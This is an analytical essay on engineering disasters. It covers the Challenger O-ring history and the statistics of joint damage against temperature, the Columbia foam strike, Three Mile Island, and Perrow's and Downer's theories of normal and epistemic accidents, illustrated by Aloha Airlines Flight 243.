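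This first signal came from a test of something else, three and a half years before the first shuttle flight. Thiokol did not think the rotation would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests to check. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the engineer Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, and the first warned that a leak could be catastrophic. In 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Engineers at one of them told him the gap was larger than any in their experience and suggested a different type of seal. Ray had found relevant expertise in a neighbouring field, but the Rogers Commission found no record that anyone told Thiokol about the visits.

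In 1980 NASA's list of critical items classed the joint as having a backup, the secondary ring. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether this ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall removed the backup classification. The joint then broke a NASA rule against relying on a single part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983. Managers at both organisations continued to describe the secondary ring as a backup in most circumstances.

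Hot gas first damaged a field joint on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. It burned away 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion found on a field joint before the accident. The damage was not mentioned in the readiness review for the next flight. Similar damage was rare for two years, but from February 1984 more than half of all missions had a damaged field joint.

A safety check may have been part of the reason. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two rings to test for leaks. Putty could hide a faulty primary ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas could shoot through a hole and strike one spot on the ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed after the accident that the leak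 check was one cause of the holes. The check probably weakened the flight hardware, unlike the high-pressure test of the Comet's front section, which had made that specimen stronger than the aircraft in service.

### Cold and warm launches in 1985

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature for any launch until then. When engineers took the boosters apart, they found that hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints and left soot in the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, said the grease was as black as coal. The soot covered an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in the other.

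Engineers called this blow-by, and it worried them more than the earlier damage. When a jet strikes a ring that has already sealed, it removes some rubber, but the ring still blocks the gas. In blow-by, the gas erodes the ring while the ring is still moving into place to seal. Boisjoly described this as a race between erosion and sealing. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, yet called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".

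Thiokol then tested how quickly O-rings recover their shape. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart at about the rate the joint opened, and timed how long the rubber took to touch both plates again:

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 100°F | The ring never lost contact |
| 75°F | It lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | It had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test |

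These results gave a mechanism for what the January flight had shown. A cold ring is stiff and cannot follow the metal as the joint opens. They also cast doubt on the secondary ring on warm days, because 2.4 seconds is four times as long as the boosters took to reach full pressure. In August Thiokol told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal if needed within the first 170 milliseconds, but that after 330 milliseconds it had only a slight chance of sealing.

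In June engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight. Nozzle joints, at the base of the booster, had a different design from field joints. In this one, the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, and gas had reached and eroded the secondary ring. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in a field joint it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held.

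A flight on 30 October complicated the argument that cold caused the blow-by. Its O-rings were at 75°F, yet soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints. Boisjoly said the soot was lighter in color and there was less of it than in January. Even so, blow-by in the field joints had now occurred on only two flights, the coldest and one of the warmer ones.

### How erosion became an accepted risk

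Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the damage of February 1984, they asked how much erosion a ring could survive. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at three times the pressure in a firing booster. Reviewers approved the next flight based on those two figures, which left a margin of about 5%. A later test found that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that this was two and a half times the worst erosion seen on a field joint, which was 0.053 inches.

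The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this reasoning in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He explained that the erosion limit came largely from an empirical curve. Engineers used ordinary physics to calculate the heat that a gas jet would deliver to the ring. To estimate how much rubber that heat would erode, they used a formula fitted to data on a similar material, in which erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some of the measurements were twice the value predicted by the curve, and others were half. An estimated maximum of 0.090 inches could therefore be wrong by a factor of two from this scatter alone.

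His main objection would have applied even if the curve had been accurate. A safety factor compares the load a part can bear with the load its designers expect. If a bridge is designed to carry a certain load without cracking, and that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the engineers do not know why the crack stopped. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so erosion showed that they had misunderstood the joint, and the limited depth of the damage on past flights did not guarantee that it would be limited on the next.

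When engineers opened a nozzle joint in June 1985, they found that its primary O-ring had eroded by almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy explained that the calculation applied only when the primary ring had sealed, and this one had not. The astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the commission, suggested that a bad prediction for the nozzle joint ought to have cast doubt on the prediction for the field joint too. Mulloy replied that a stronger leak check would reveal a faulty ring, and that the field joints already underwent that check.

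Mulloy responded to the nozzle damage by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle, which meant that each review had to address the problem before the next flight. He then waived the constraint for every flight up to and including Challenger's, and his superiors who approved launches did not know that it existed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request, but the system recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch.

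NASA had a procedure that made such decisions routine. Engineers wrote a "retention rationale" giving reasons to keep each critical part, and managers used it to grant a waiver. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these documents were used to justify existing designs, with little effort made to find ways to remove the failure mode. For the O-rings, the rationale cited the Titan's record and the 1977 pressure tests, though the Titan's ring did a different job and those tests had revealed the joint rotation.

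### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 20°F overnight and reach only about 26°F by launch time. They estimated that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight. After a first call with Marshall, they made charts, some by hand, and faxed them to Alabama and Florida. The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m.

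The charts, about 14 in all, showed the damage to the rings on earlier flights and the results of bench tests and ground firings. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary ring, so that it might still be moving when the joint opened and the secondary ring lost contact. If the primary ring then failed, the secondary would no longer work as a backup. He compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

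Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had much more of it, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy saw nothing in the data to change the existing rationale for flying. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one. Such a rule, he said, might delay launches until April. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

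Thiokol's staff in Utah left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided among themselves to recommend the launch. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that Thiokol could not have proved this, because even on the day of the accident five of the six field joints held.

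The charts did not plot O-ring damage against temperature for all the flights. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F, and left out the undamaged flights, which had all been warm.

NASA also had evidence supporting its position. Thiokol had fired three full-size motors on the ground with joints at 40, 45 and 49°F, and none had shown O-ring damage. In two laboratory tests at 30°F, the rings had sealed in time. But neither kind of test was representative of this failure. Technicians assembled the ground motors horizontally and smoothed the putty by hand before firing, so the putty was less likely to have the holes that let gas through in flight. The laboratory tests used a rigid fixture instead of a joint that opened.

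The 53°F limit was also weak as an engineering argument. It was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had shown serious blow-by, and nobody had derived it from the properties of the rubber. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, later said he could see why NASA questioned the limit, but could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F when the motor was not qualified for such cold.

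### Fitting damage to temperature

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a reanalysis of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. (One set had sunk.) Count a field joint as damaged if its primary ring showed erosion, blow-by or excessive heating. Seven flights had damage:

- two joints at 53°F
- one joint each at 57, 58 and 63°F
- one joint on each of two flights at 70°F
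- two joints at 75°F

The other 16 flights had no damage, and their joints were between 66 and 81°F. The four coldest flights all had damage. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 23, the chance of this would be 1 in 253.

Logistic regression turns the pattern into a curve. Let p be the chance that any one field joint is damaged at temperature T. A straight line for p itself would eventually predict chances below zero or above one, so the method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and chooses the line that makes the observed damage most probable. With six joints per flight, treated as independent, all 23 flights give

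ln[p/(1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156T

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%. Fitting the same equation to only the seven flights with damage gives a slope of almost exactly zero:

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage per joint, all 23 flights | Chance per joint, damaged flights only |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 22% |
| 60°F | 14% | 21% |
| 53°F | 26% | 21% |
| 31°F | 82% | 21% |

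At 31°F, the estimated temperature of Challenger's joints, the full flight data predict damage to about five of the six joints. With only the seven damaged flights, the prediction is about one joint at any temperature. Leaving out the other flights removes the evidence that warm joints were usually undamaged, which is most of the information about temperature.

The Rogers Commission linked the damage to the stronger leak check as well as to temperature. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's 1988 report, included both factors in a regression for erosion and found a clear effect of temperature but no statistically significant effect of pressure. With only 23 flights, this is weak evidence that pressure was harmless. At the upper end of the 90% interval, the increase from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch would multiply the odds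 of erosion by 11.

### From damage to joint failure

A damaged ring is not a failed joint. All seven flights with damage came home safely, so the 82% is not an estimate of the chance that Challenger would be lost. To estimate that, an analyst needs the chance that damage goes on to defeat both rings. The National Research Council broke the sequence into four steps, and Hoadley sat on the committee that published it. For one joint at 31°F:

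1. The primary ring erodes: 0.95. (This comes from the regression on erosion alone, so it differs from the 82% for damage of any kind.)
2. Gas passes the eroded ring: 0.292, from 7 cases in 24.
3. The gas erodes the secondary ring: 0.286, from 2 cases in 7.
4. The eroded secondary ring fails: unknown, because it had never happened.

Multiplying the first three gives about 0.079. Call the fourth number q. The chance that at least one of the six joints fails is then

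1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Setting q to about 0.29 in this formula reproduces both estimates. Only the value for the first step changes with temperature, from 0.95 at 31°F to about 0.13 at 60°F.

Waiting for a 60°F day would therefore have cut the risk by a factor of about six, but the remaining 2% risk per flight would still mean losing a shuttle about once every 50 launches. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but that record could not show which estimate was right because, by the rule of three, it was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

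The least certain number in the calculation is q. Only two secondary rings had suffered heat damage in flight, and both held. At the 95% confidence level, two successes in two trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, which would raise the chance of losing a joint at 31°F to about 32%. The risk could also be lower. With q at 0.25, the National Research Council gave a 90% interval of 1.0% to 11.8% for the mission, so 13% is high by that calculation, but even 1% is a thousand times the managers' figure.

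### Extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight

The coldest previous launch was at 53°F, so a prediction for 31°F extrapolates 22 degrees beyond data that span only 28. The regression's 90% interval for the chance of damage to each joint is 7% to 24% at 60°F and 24% to 98% at 31°F. The lower end of the 31°F interval is about the same as the estimate for 53°F, so the flight data alone barely rule out the possibility that the extra cold would have made no difference.

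The coldest flight strongly affects the result. Without it, the prediction for 31°F falls from 82% to about 65%, with an interval from 5% to 99%. All these intervals also assume that the logistic curve keeps its shape below 53°F, which no flight had tested. According to the Rogers Commission, the temperatures themselves were estimated from a thermal model of the booster's surface, on the assumption that the rings were as cold as the surface.

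The three cold ground firings provide a check on the curve. If those motors had behaved like flight boosters, the curve would have predicted damage in about 61% of joints at 40°F, 47% at 45°F and 36% at 49°F. With three joints per motor, the chance of finding no damage would have been less than 1 in 400. Anyone who assumed that the firings represented flight conditions would have had good reason to reject the curve. The hand-smoothed putty is a good reason to doubt that assumption, but only someone who knew that holes in the putty matter would recognise this.

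The bench tests on cold rubber reached only 50°F, but they gave a physical reason to expect the problem to get worse at lower temperatures, since rubber continues to stiffen as it cools. Thiokol knew of this mechanism by June 1985. It indicates the direction of the effect outside the tested range, which the regression cannot establish by itself, though the regression does give a rough size for the effect. An engineer with both could have shown that 31°F was far more dangerous than 70°F and that nobody knew how much more, but could not have proved that the joint would fail.

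### Explanations for the decision

Some writers blame poor analysis. The psychologist Frederick Lighthall argued in 1991 that engineers at both organisations lacked the statistical training to look for a relationship between temperature and damage across all the flights. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, made a similar case in a 1997 book. He plotted a damage score against temperature for every flight and extended the temperature axis to the forecast for launch day, which showed a wide gap between the earlier flights and the planned launch. He thought such a chart would have stopped the launch. The Rogers Commission had also concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with cold.

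Boisjoly replied in 2002, in a paper with the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They said that Tufte had used temperatures the engineers did not have that night, had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and had plotted the wrong effect, because the engineers were worried about blow-by, not damage in general. The record supports them on the last point. A chart of field-joint blow-by alone would have shown two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, and no obvious trend. The case against launching rested on the amount of soot and the behaviour of cold rubber, and Boisjoly presented both.

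A complete chart of damage would still have helped, because it would have shown how many warm flights had returned without O-ring damage. That would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, which undermined the engineers' case more than anything else. But Lighthall and Tufte overstate how much the failure was a matter of technique. Thiokol had told NASA eleven months earlier that cold made blow-by more likely, and its engineers made the right recommendation that evening without a regression.

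The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers see a result outside what the design predicts, analyze it, find a reason to accept it and fly again. When the next flight succeeds, they come to regard the anomaly as normal and make the next decision on that basis. Vaughan argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, and that no one could easily see a clear signal of danger because each step was small and came with a written justification.

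This fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well. Erosion, which was never supposed to happen, came to have an allowable depth, and reviewers kept asking whether each new case lay within past experience. But not everyone involved came to see the damage as normal. Ray objected from the start. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, who managed the boosters' ignition system at Thiokol, opened a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. Acceptance of the damage was strongest among the managers who approved flights.

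The commission put more weight on management. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Charles Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who was two levels above him in the launch chain. They discussed the weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he considered the question settled at his own level.

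Pressure best explains why Thiokol changed its mind within half an hour, since no new measurements arrived in that time. It does not explain why boosters with a known fault were on the launch pad at all. Vaughan's account explains that better, because the joint might have failed on some other day even if Thiokol had kept opposing this launch. The missing chart mattered less than either, though without it the engineers had no good answer when NASA demanded one.

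### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris. But foam had come off on most flights with usable pictures, and the shuttles had always returned. Managers came to treat dents in the heat-resistant tiles as damage to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA kept flying while engineers studied the cause. The investigation board compared the foam with the O-rings and cited Vaughan's work.

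While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an empirical formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles. Crater was based on tests with small projectiles, and the largest piece of foam in those tests had a volume of about 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted that it would go all the way through the tile, but the engineers discounted this because the formula usually overestimated damage from small debris, and they assumed it would do the same for large debris. For the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material, they used another formula, based on tests with ice.

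Engineers asked for satellite or telescope pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. As with the O-rings, the engineers had to show that there was a problem before they could get the evidence to look for one. In July 2003, five months after the accident, investigators ran the decisive test. They fired a piece of foam of about the estimated size and speed at a section of wing edge from another shuttle, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

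## Normal accidents and epistemic accidents, from 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a handful of faults at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania caused about half of a reactor's core to melt. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on the accident, arguing that some systems will eventually fail badly however well people design and run them. John Downer later proposed a second kind of unavoidable accident. His main example was the Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. If Perrow and Downer are right, there are failures that no improvement in theory or testing could reveal in time. The histories of these two accidents give some reason to doubt that either was such a failure.

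### Three Mile Island, fault by fault

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. This water passed its heat to a separate supply, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if water does not cover it.

1. Workers were clearing a blocked filter in the feedwater system. Moisture leaked into the controls of some valves, the valves closed, and the feedwater stopped.
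2. Backup pumps started automatically, but valves in their pipes were closed when they should have been open. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.
3. With nothing carrying the heat away, the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it was meant to, and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and reactor water escaped through it.
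4. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.
5. Emergency pumps began to add water. The operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's pipes with the relief valve at its top. That level was rising, because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water towards the open valve. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water.

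For more than two hours, nobody in the control room understood that the reactor was losing water. By the time someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, much of the core had been dry long enough to suffer severe damage. The building around the reactor held in most of the radioactive material.

### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow started from the fact that a large plant always has something slightly wrong with it. Valves stick and bulbs fail, and engineers provide backups because they cannot eliminate such faults. Perrow argued that small faults can combine to defeat the backups, and that two properties of a system make this likely.

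The first is interactive complexity. In what Perrow called a linear system, such as an assembly line, parts affect each other in a familiar order that people can see. In a complex system, they affect each other in unfamiliar ways that operators may not be able to see. A plant with 10,000 parts has about 50 million possible pairs of parts and 167 billion possible groups of three, too many for anyone to analyze.

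The second property is tight coupling, which means that one event leads quickly and automatically to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Downer gives a university as an example of a system that is complex but loosely coupled, since the physics department carries on if the sociology department collapses. Perrow said nuclear plants have both properties.

Some invented numbers show why he thought such accidents inevitable. Suppose a plant has a billion harmful combinations of faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one occurs is

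1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

An engineer who examined any one combination would be right to call it negligible.

By "normal" Perrow meant inevitable, not common. He did not count the Bhopal chemical leak or Chernobyl as normal accidents, and he thought better management could prevent most others. For the few that were normal, the only certain protection was not to build the system.

### Was Three Mile Island foreseeable?

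Much of the same sequence had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was happening and closed the second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it had little heat to remove, and the fuel was unharmed. Early in 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues in writing that the same response at higher power could uncover the core. The company had still not given its customers' operators new instructions when the accident happened at Three Mile Island.

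The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, also provided relevant theory. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown, and it stressed operator errors. It had analyzed reactors from other manufacturers, so it contained no calculation for this design, but it gave a reason to ask how operators would recognise a small leak.

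Downer writes that the exact combination of faults might never recur if the plant ran for ten thousand years. That may be true of the exact combination, which included a tag hanging over a light. But a presidential commission concluded that the eight minutes without backup feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from adding to the confusion. The essential faults were a stuck valve, a misleading light and a rule about the water level that did not work when water was escaping from the top of the pressuriser. (Downer's summary has the relief valve failing to open. It failed to close, which made it a small leak of the kind the study had emphasised.)

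Dunn had described the path from the stuck valve to a damaged core, including the operators' mistake, so at least one engineer had foreseen the accident. His knowledge did not reach the operators. Perrow could reply that this warning stands out only in hindsight, since a manufacturer's files contain many warnings about faults that never hurt anyone. That is a fair objection to treating every stuck valve as a signal, but Dunn's warning also explained how the stuck valve could lead to core damage.

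Perrow's theory explains the operators' confusion better than it explains the accident as a whole. In the first minutes, the operators faced more than a hundred alarms and instruments that seemed to contradict each other. Few people could have worked out the cause quickly without having heard of Davis-Besse.

### Perrow's critics

Barry Turner had already called disasters "failures of foresight" because unheeded warnings preceded them. Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance is one explanation of why people ignore such warnings. People could in principle prevent a disaster that has warnings, though Turner accepted that this can be extremely hard in practice. Davis-Besse makes Three Mile Island look much more like Turner's kind of accident than Perrow's.

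A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their high-reliability theory attributes this record to habits such as constant training, open reporting of mistakes, and letting whoever knows most about a problem make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. The choice of cases is a weakness, because researchers cannot tell whether these habits made the difference unless they also look for them in organisations that had disasters.

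Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide. Although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour high-reliability theory, he found a series of close calls, including false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Downer thinks the two schools are compatible, because few critics deny that normal accidents exist. The critics mostly disagree about how many there are and whether the idea is useful.

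The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 suggests that the habits and machines that make a system reliable can also create risks. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) examine the crash in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*. The aircraft briefly lost its speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, from which the crew never recovered, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Automation has helped reduce accidents overall, but long-haul pilots now spend very little time flying by hand, so they have had little practice when the autopilot suddenly disconnects. Oliver and colleagues add that designers struggle to foresee such interactions between people and machines. This supports Perrow's point about complexity, although more practice in manual flying is an obvious remedy.

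The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's theory offers little help with prevention and that its categories are vague. For example, Perrow counted accidents caused by the DC-10 airliner's cargo door as normal, but Downer points out that the door latch was a single point of failure, so by Perrow's definition they were not normal accidents. In a 2001 paper, Hopkins argued that bad management and poor communication explained even Three Mile Island.

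Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, also criticised Perrow's categories as vague. In 2009, she and her colleagues judged Perrow needlessly pessimistic and the Berkeley group too optimistic. If interactions and tight coupling cause accidents, designers can try to remove some interactions and build in more time to respond. At Three Mile Island, they could have started with an instrument that showed the valve's true position.

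Downer replies to Hopkins that the theory is valuable because it makes people accept that they cannot prevent every accident. That warning is useful to people deciding whether to build a plant, but much less useful to the engineers who run one, particularly if nobody can tell which accidents were normal until after they happen.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 had levelled off at 24,000 feet on a short flight between Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of its upper cabin tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. Eight other people were seriously injured, but the pilots landed safely on Maui with most of the first-class section open to the sky.

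Perrow's theory does not cover this accident, because one part failed from one known cause, metal fatigue. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* traces the failure to the lap joints, where the edge of one skin panel overlapped the next by about three inches. Each joint had three rows of rivets, but on early 737s the designers intended a layer of adhesive to carry the load from cabin pressure. Workers had to store the adhesive at dry-ice temperature until they used it. If it was too cold when they applied it, water condensed in the joint, and if it warmed too soon, it began to set. Some areas therefore bonded badly or not at all. Moisture got into the gaps and corroded the metal, and the corrosion forced the panels further apart.

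The rivets then had to carry the load. Their holes were countersunk through the full thickness of the upper skin, which left a knife edge where stress was high, much as at the Comet's rivet holes. Small cracks began at many neighbouring holes, a condition called multiple-site damage.

The designers had prepared for a long crack by dividing the skin into squares of about 10 inches with metal strips called tear straps. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out gradually. The design allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of cabin. The skin flapped open as predicted, and the holes were shorter than 40 inches.

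But the metal around those holes was sound. Suppose instead that the rivets are an inch apart and every hole has a quarter-inch crack on each side. No crack would be longer than a quarter of an inch, yet at least half the metal along the row would be cracked. When the strip between two holes breaks, the strips on either side must carry its load. Because they are already weak, they can break one after another. On Flight 243, the small cracks joined into one too long for the tear straps to contain.

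### Why 150,000 test cycles did not reveal it

Boeing had also tested the 737 for fatigue. It pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the designers intended, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, 60% of the number in the test.

The test counted pressurisations because engineers believed, with good reason, that these were the main cause of fatigue in a cabin. But the test fuselage was new, well bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had badly bonded joints and had always operated in warm, salty air. Corrosion takes time as well as moisture, so a short test that simulates decades of flights leaves most of it out. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but it was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii.

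Aloha's inspection schedule also allowed about 50% more flights between the heaviest inspections than Boeing's did. Aloha planned these inspections every 15,000 flying hours, while Boeing recommended every 20,000, but Aloha's flights were so short that it made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed.

### How much warning there was

Downer describes the accident as one that nobody could have foreseen. The record set out by the FAA suggests that people foresaw part of it:

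- In 1970 an airline reported corrosion in the lap joints.
- In 1972 Boeing stopped using the cold-bonded joint on new aircraft.
- In 1974 reports came in of tear straps coming loose, and Boeing advised airlines to look for fatigue cracks in the joints, although nobody had yet found any.
- In 1987, after airlines had found cracks in several joints, Boeing issued an alert that covered all the lap joints. The FAA made inspections compulsory only for the two joints it considered most likely to crack, and a different joint failed on Flight 243.

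Aloha had done the compulsory inspection on one of those two joints and repaired it, but investigators found cracks there that the required electrical test should have detected. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, blamed the airline's maintenance and listed the FAA's narrow order as a contributing cause. One board member dissented and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, wanted to spread the responsibility across the whole airline system, which had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft.

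Engineers did not foresee that the cracks would join up so suddenly. They had thought a leaking joint would be easy to notice and no more than a nuisance. When regulators introduced extra inspections for older airliners, they left out the thin cabin skin because they believed any serious damage there would be obvious. Inspecting the skin might have revealed the cracks.

By 1988 the belief had less support than Downer's account implies. It depended on tear straps that were known to come loose, and in 1981 another 737 had broken up over Taiwan after corrosion caused a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The damage was in the lower fuselage, so it was not direct evidence of a problem with the joints in the roof. But the accident showed that a corroded 737 might not decompress safely.

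### How a theory and its test can share an error

Downer's concept of an epistemic accident does not depend on Aloha. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) begins with the point that an unlimited number of things could affect a test. Testers can control only some of them, so they decide which ones matter based on what they already believe. If a mistaken belief also guided the design, the test may leave out the condition that would have exposed the mistake. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

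The flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan are a simple example. Their designers relied on an estimate of the largest earthquake likely to occur offshore, and therefore of the largest tsunami. Regulators assessed the defences with models that used the same estimate. The assessment could have caught a wall that was too low for the expected wave, but it could not have shown that the expected wave was too small. (Downer acknowledges that the estimate was arguably out of date by the time of the accident in 2011, which makes it less clearly an epistemic accident.)

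Downer compares such accidents with Perrow's:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small faults that combine unexpectedly | A well-founded belief that proves false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Foreseeable? | No | No |
| Likely to recur? | Not in the same form | Yes, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new about the parts | Where their theories and tests were wrong |

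The most important practical difference is that epistemic accidents tend to recur, because a false belief behind a design affects every copy of it. Two Comets broke up within three months for this reason. If Flight 243 had been lost in the ocean along with the evidence, other early 737s would probably have failed in the same way. Instead, the investigation led to new inspections, replacement of parts of the joints, and a rule requiring manufacturers to show by full-scale testing that this kind of widespread cracking will not occur within an aircraft's design life.

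Three Mile Island, Perrow's best example of a normal accident, does not fit that category neatly. Much of the sequence had happened before, and the accident taught engineers that the water level in the pressuriser could mislead operators about the amount of water in the reactor. In terms of recurrence and learning, it looks more like an epistemic accident, except that some engineers already knew by 1979 that the pressuriser level could be misleading.

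### Does "not certain to be detected" mean "unavoidable"?

Downer is right that nobody can be certain of having found every false belief behind a design, but this does not mean that any particular false belief was impossible to find.

Suppose a design depends on 100 false beliefs, each of which will cause an accident unless engineers catch it in time, and they have a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one accident is almost inevitable. The expected number is five, even though the engineers had a very good chance of preventing any one of them. Raising their success rate to 99% would reduce the expected number to one. The word "unavoidable" describes the total fairly well, but it also suggests that nothing more could have been done to prevent a particular accident, which the argument does not show.

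One of Downer's own examples supports this reading. In the 1990s a German company modified a soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Downer, American regulators' early tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in soil with living micro-organisms, and the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. The danger the bacterium would have posed in the wild is disputed. The lead researcher withdrew a claim that regulators had approved field trials, and conceded that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Still, before anyone released the bacterium, a test showed that soil organisms mattered. The Oregon researchers discovered this because they had different ideas from the regulators about what might be relevant.

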